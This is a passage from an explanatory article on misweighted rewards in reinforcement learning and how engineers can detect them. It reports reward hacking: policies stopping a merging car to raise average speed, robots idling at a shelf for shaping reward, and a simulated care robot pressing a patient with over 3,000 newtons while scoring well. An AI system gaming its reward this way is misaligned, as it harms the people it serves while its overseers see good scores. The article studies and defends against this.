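Only one of the four misweightings did harm as the networks grew, compared with four of the five other errors. In the epidemic task, underweighting health did no harm but omitting political cost did, which is consistent with a small weight having a different effect from a weight of zero. Pan and colleagues class that omission as the use of a different measure. They chose the nine errors, so the proportions don't show how often misweighting is harmful in practice. The Riverraid misweighting also did harm when they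 varied training length instead of network size. The true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued.

Sudden shifts are harder to guard against than a gradual decline. When the reward was average speed, small networks slowed the motorway traffic slightly to let a car merge, while larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. The people in the stopped car never got to work, but average speed rose because the many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down.

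Something similar could happen in the warehouse without any change in the weights. Suppose the learned w is 0.55 but the robot is too clumsy to run A. It runs C, which is what a designer with a true w of 0.5 wants, so the error in w does no harm. After an upgrade makes A possible, the robot switches to it, and its safety score drops from 8 to 1.

In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the wrong reward and the true one were positively correlated across runs, even when optimising the wrong reward did harm. So an engineer can't rule out this harm by checking that the two usually rise together.

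*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested systems in which a language model writes a reward and then revises it based on how the trained policy performs. Most of these rewards were weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjusted the coefficients. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then hand-wrote policies that earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot. These results show that high scores can still accompany unwanted behaviour, though they don't isolate the effect of wrong weights.

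### How experts arrive at wrong numbers

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected first-hand accounts of how the rewards in eight publications were designed, and all eight had used some version of a linear reward tuned by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

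Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with experience or training in the field, mostly doctoral students, design a reward for a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent has to avoid hunger for as long as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants assigned a reward to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked, but 97% of participants added something else.

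When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards led to the right optimal behaviour, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. Most participants had rated how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up over time. One gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being thirsty. The best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink forever.

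Participants also tended to fit their rewards to a particular learning algorithm. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate computer experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed after training on them. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07). Engineers should therefore retest tuned weights after changing the discount factor. All these results come from one simple task, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

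Experts often reward intermediate steps to speed up learning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this can go badly wrong even when the extra reward is small. We can picture its three-state example as a warehouse robot that handles rush orders. The robot waits an average of 100 steps for an order and earns nothing during that time. It then spends one step at the shelf, where it loses 1 point, and one step delivering the order, which earns 100. Over a long period it averages 99/102, or about 0.97 points per step.

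Now suppose the learned reward gives 5 points for each step at the shelf, because going there leads to a delivery. Under this reward, a robot that completes its deliveries earns (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03 points per step, while one that stays at the shelf earns 5. Training therefore encourages the robot to stay at the shelf, even though staying there earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. The same would happen with any shelf reward above about 0.99 per step.

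The comparisons described in earlier sections can produce this error. A designer may like a clip that ends with the robot at the shelf because a delivery will follow. If people judge single steps by the immediate reward plus what they expect to come later, the usual Bradley-Terry fit learns the long-run value of each state instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two. Marklund and colleagues cite the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to the key. They expect trouble wherever the real goal can rarely be reached but a step towards it is easy to repeat. However, their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that their definition of the error is probably too strict for real systems.

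### Inspect each objective separately

After training, an engineer should look at the policy's score on each objective before looking at the weighted total. In the warehouse, the change from C to A is immediately visible in the safety score but not in the total. The engineer should also check the worst shifts, since an average can hide them, and measure things the reward leaves out. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated robot that scratched a patient's itch did well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

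This check takes less work than the others when separate scores already exist. Learned scores may be wrong in ways that the weighted total doesn't show, as with the false safety scores discussed earlier. Rare events also take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that injuries happen on fewer than one shift in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 shifts without an injury.

### Vary the weights and watch for jumps

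The engineer can retrain the system with slightly different weights and compare the results. The robot switches from policy C to policy A at a w of about 0.54, close to the learned value of 0.55. A plot of the best weighted score wouldn't reveal the switch, because that score only rises from 5.88 at w = 0.53 to 5.95 at w = 0.55, so the engineer has to plot throughput and safety separately. If either jumps at a weight that the designer's answers allow, it is worth asking her about the policies on both sides of the jump.

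The main drawback is the computation required. Raising and lowering each of three weights once, with five training runs per setting to distinguish a jump from chance variation, takes 30 extra runs. A model that accepts the weights as an input avoids most of this retraining. But the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues found came from larger networks, not different weights, so the engineer should repeat the check whenever the system becomes more capable.

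### Show the designer what the system does

A designer who misunderstands how a system works can approve a reward and still dislike the behaviour it produces. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give the example of a supervisor who has confused two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Any reward that looks right to her will make the robot press the wrong switch. They propose asking which states she expects the robot to reach or avoid, since those expectations still apply when her beliefs about the switches are wrong. Showing her the trained behaviour would also expose the confusion.

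*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a way to measure how closely the preferences implied by a reward match a person's preferences over sets of runs. The paper acknowledges that the measure can mislead an engineer if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

Watching videos of a trained policy takes the designer's time, and some harms don't show in them. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated such videos. Their judgements of whether the robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark score when it handled objects on a table (0.78), but poorly when it assisted a patient (0.36) or controlled a humanoid (0.26). Contact force can't be seen in a video, so the designer needs force measurements as well. The raters also agreed less about whether behaviour was natural (0.54) than about whether the robot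 had done the task (0.83). These figures are rough because there were only two raters.

An automatic detector could save some of the designer's time by flagging policies that act very differently from one she already trusts. Pan and colleagues tested several such detectors. On the two traffic misweightings, the better ones gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 81% and 89% of the time. However, every detector they report did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of the five tasks. The tests were also small, with at most 23 policies per task.

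### Ask again in new environments

In Booth and colleagues' study, moving the food and water further apart caused the drop from 83% to 47%. An engineer who tested only the easier layouts would have accepted many of the faulty rewards. For the warehouse robot, useful variations to test might include narrower aisles, more people on the floor or a surface that damages easily.

It isn't obvious which environments to test a reward in. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) compared environments chosen by an algorithm with random ones and with ones that looked difficult. In tests with a simulated designer, the algorithm's choices led to better rewards than either alternative. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. For example, the simulated car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, which gave the designer a reason to correct the reward.

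The engineer must simulate these situations, compute the system's behaviour in each one, and then ask the designer more questions. A fault that the simulator can't reproduce will remain hidden.

### Act cautiously across the remaining weightings

Some uncertainty about the weights will remain after these checks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined their uncertain reward with risk-averse planning. Suppose w could be anything from 0.5 to 0.6 in the warehouse example, and the robot has to run one of its four deterministic policies. The table shows the most the designer could lose under each policy if her trade-off is a weighted sum.

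| Policy | Largest regret for w from 0.5 to 0.6 | Meets a safety floor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | No |
| B | 0.6 | Yes |
| C | 0.8 | Yes |
| D | 1.8 | Yes |

Minimax regret over the weights alone selects A, despite its safety score of 1. If the engineer thinks the designer might also require a safety score of at least 4, A is too risky. B is then the best choice, because it meets that requirement and is never more than 0.6 points behind. To be cautious, the engineer therefore has to consider different rules for combining the objectives as well as different weights.

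Guarding against a wrong weighting sacrifices some performance that the designer might have preferred to keep. If her w is 0.6 and she has no floor, she loses 0.6 points on average when the robot runs B instead of A. The loss grows as the engineer takes more possibilities seriously. If any unmentioned objective could matter to any extent, almost any action might do serious harm, and the robot would stay parked.
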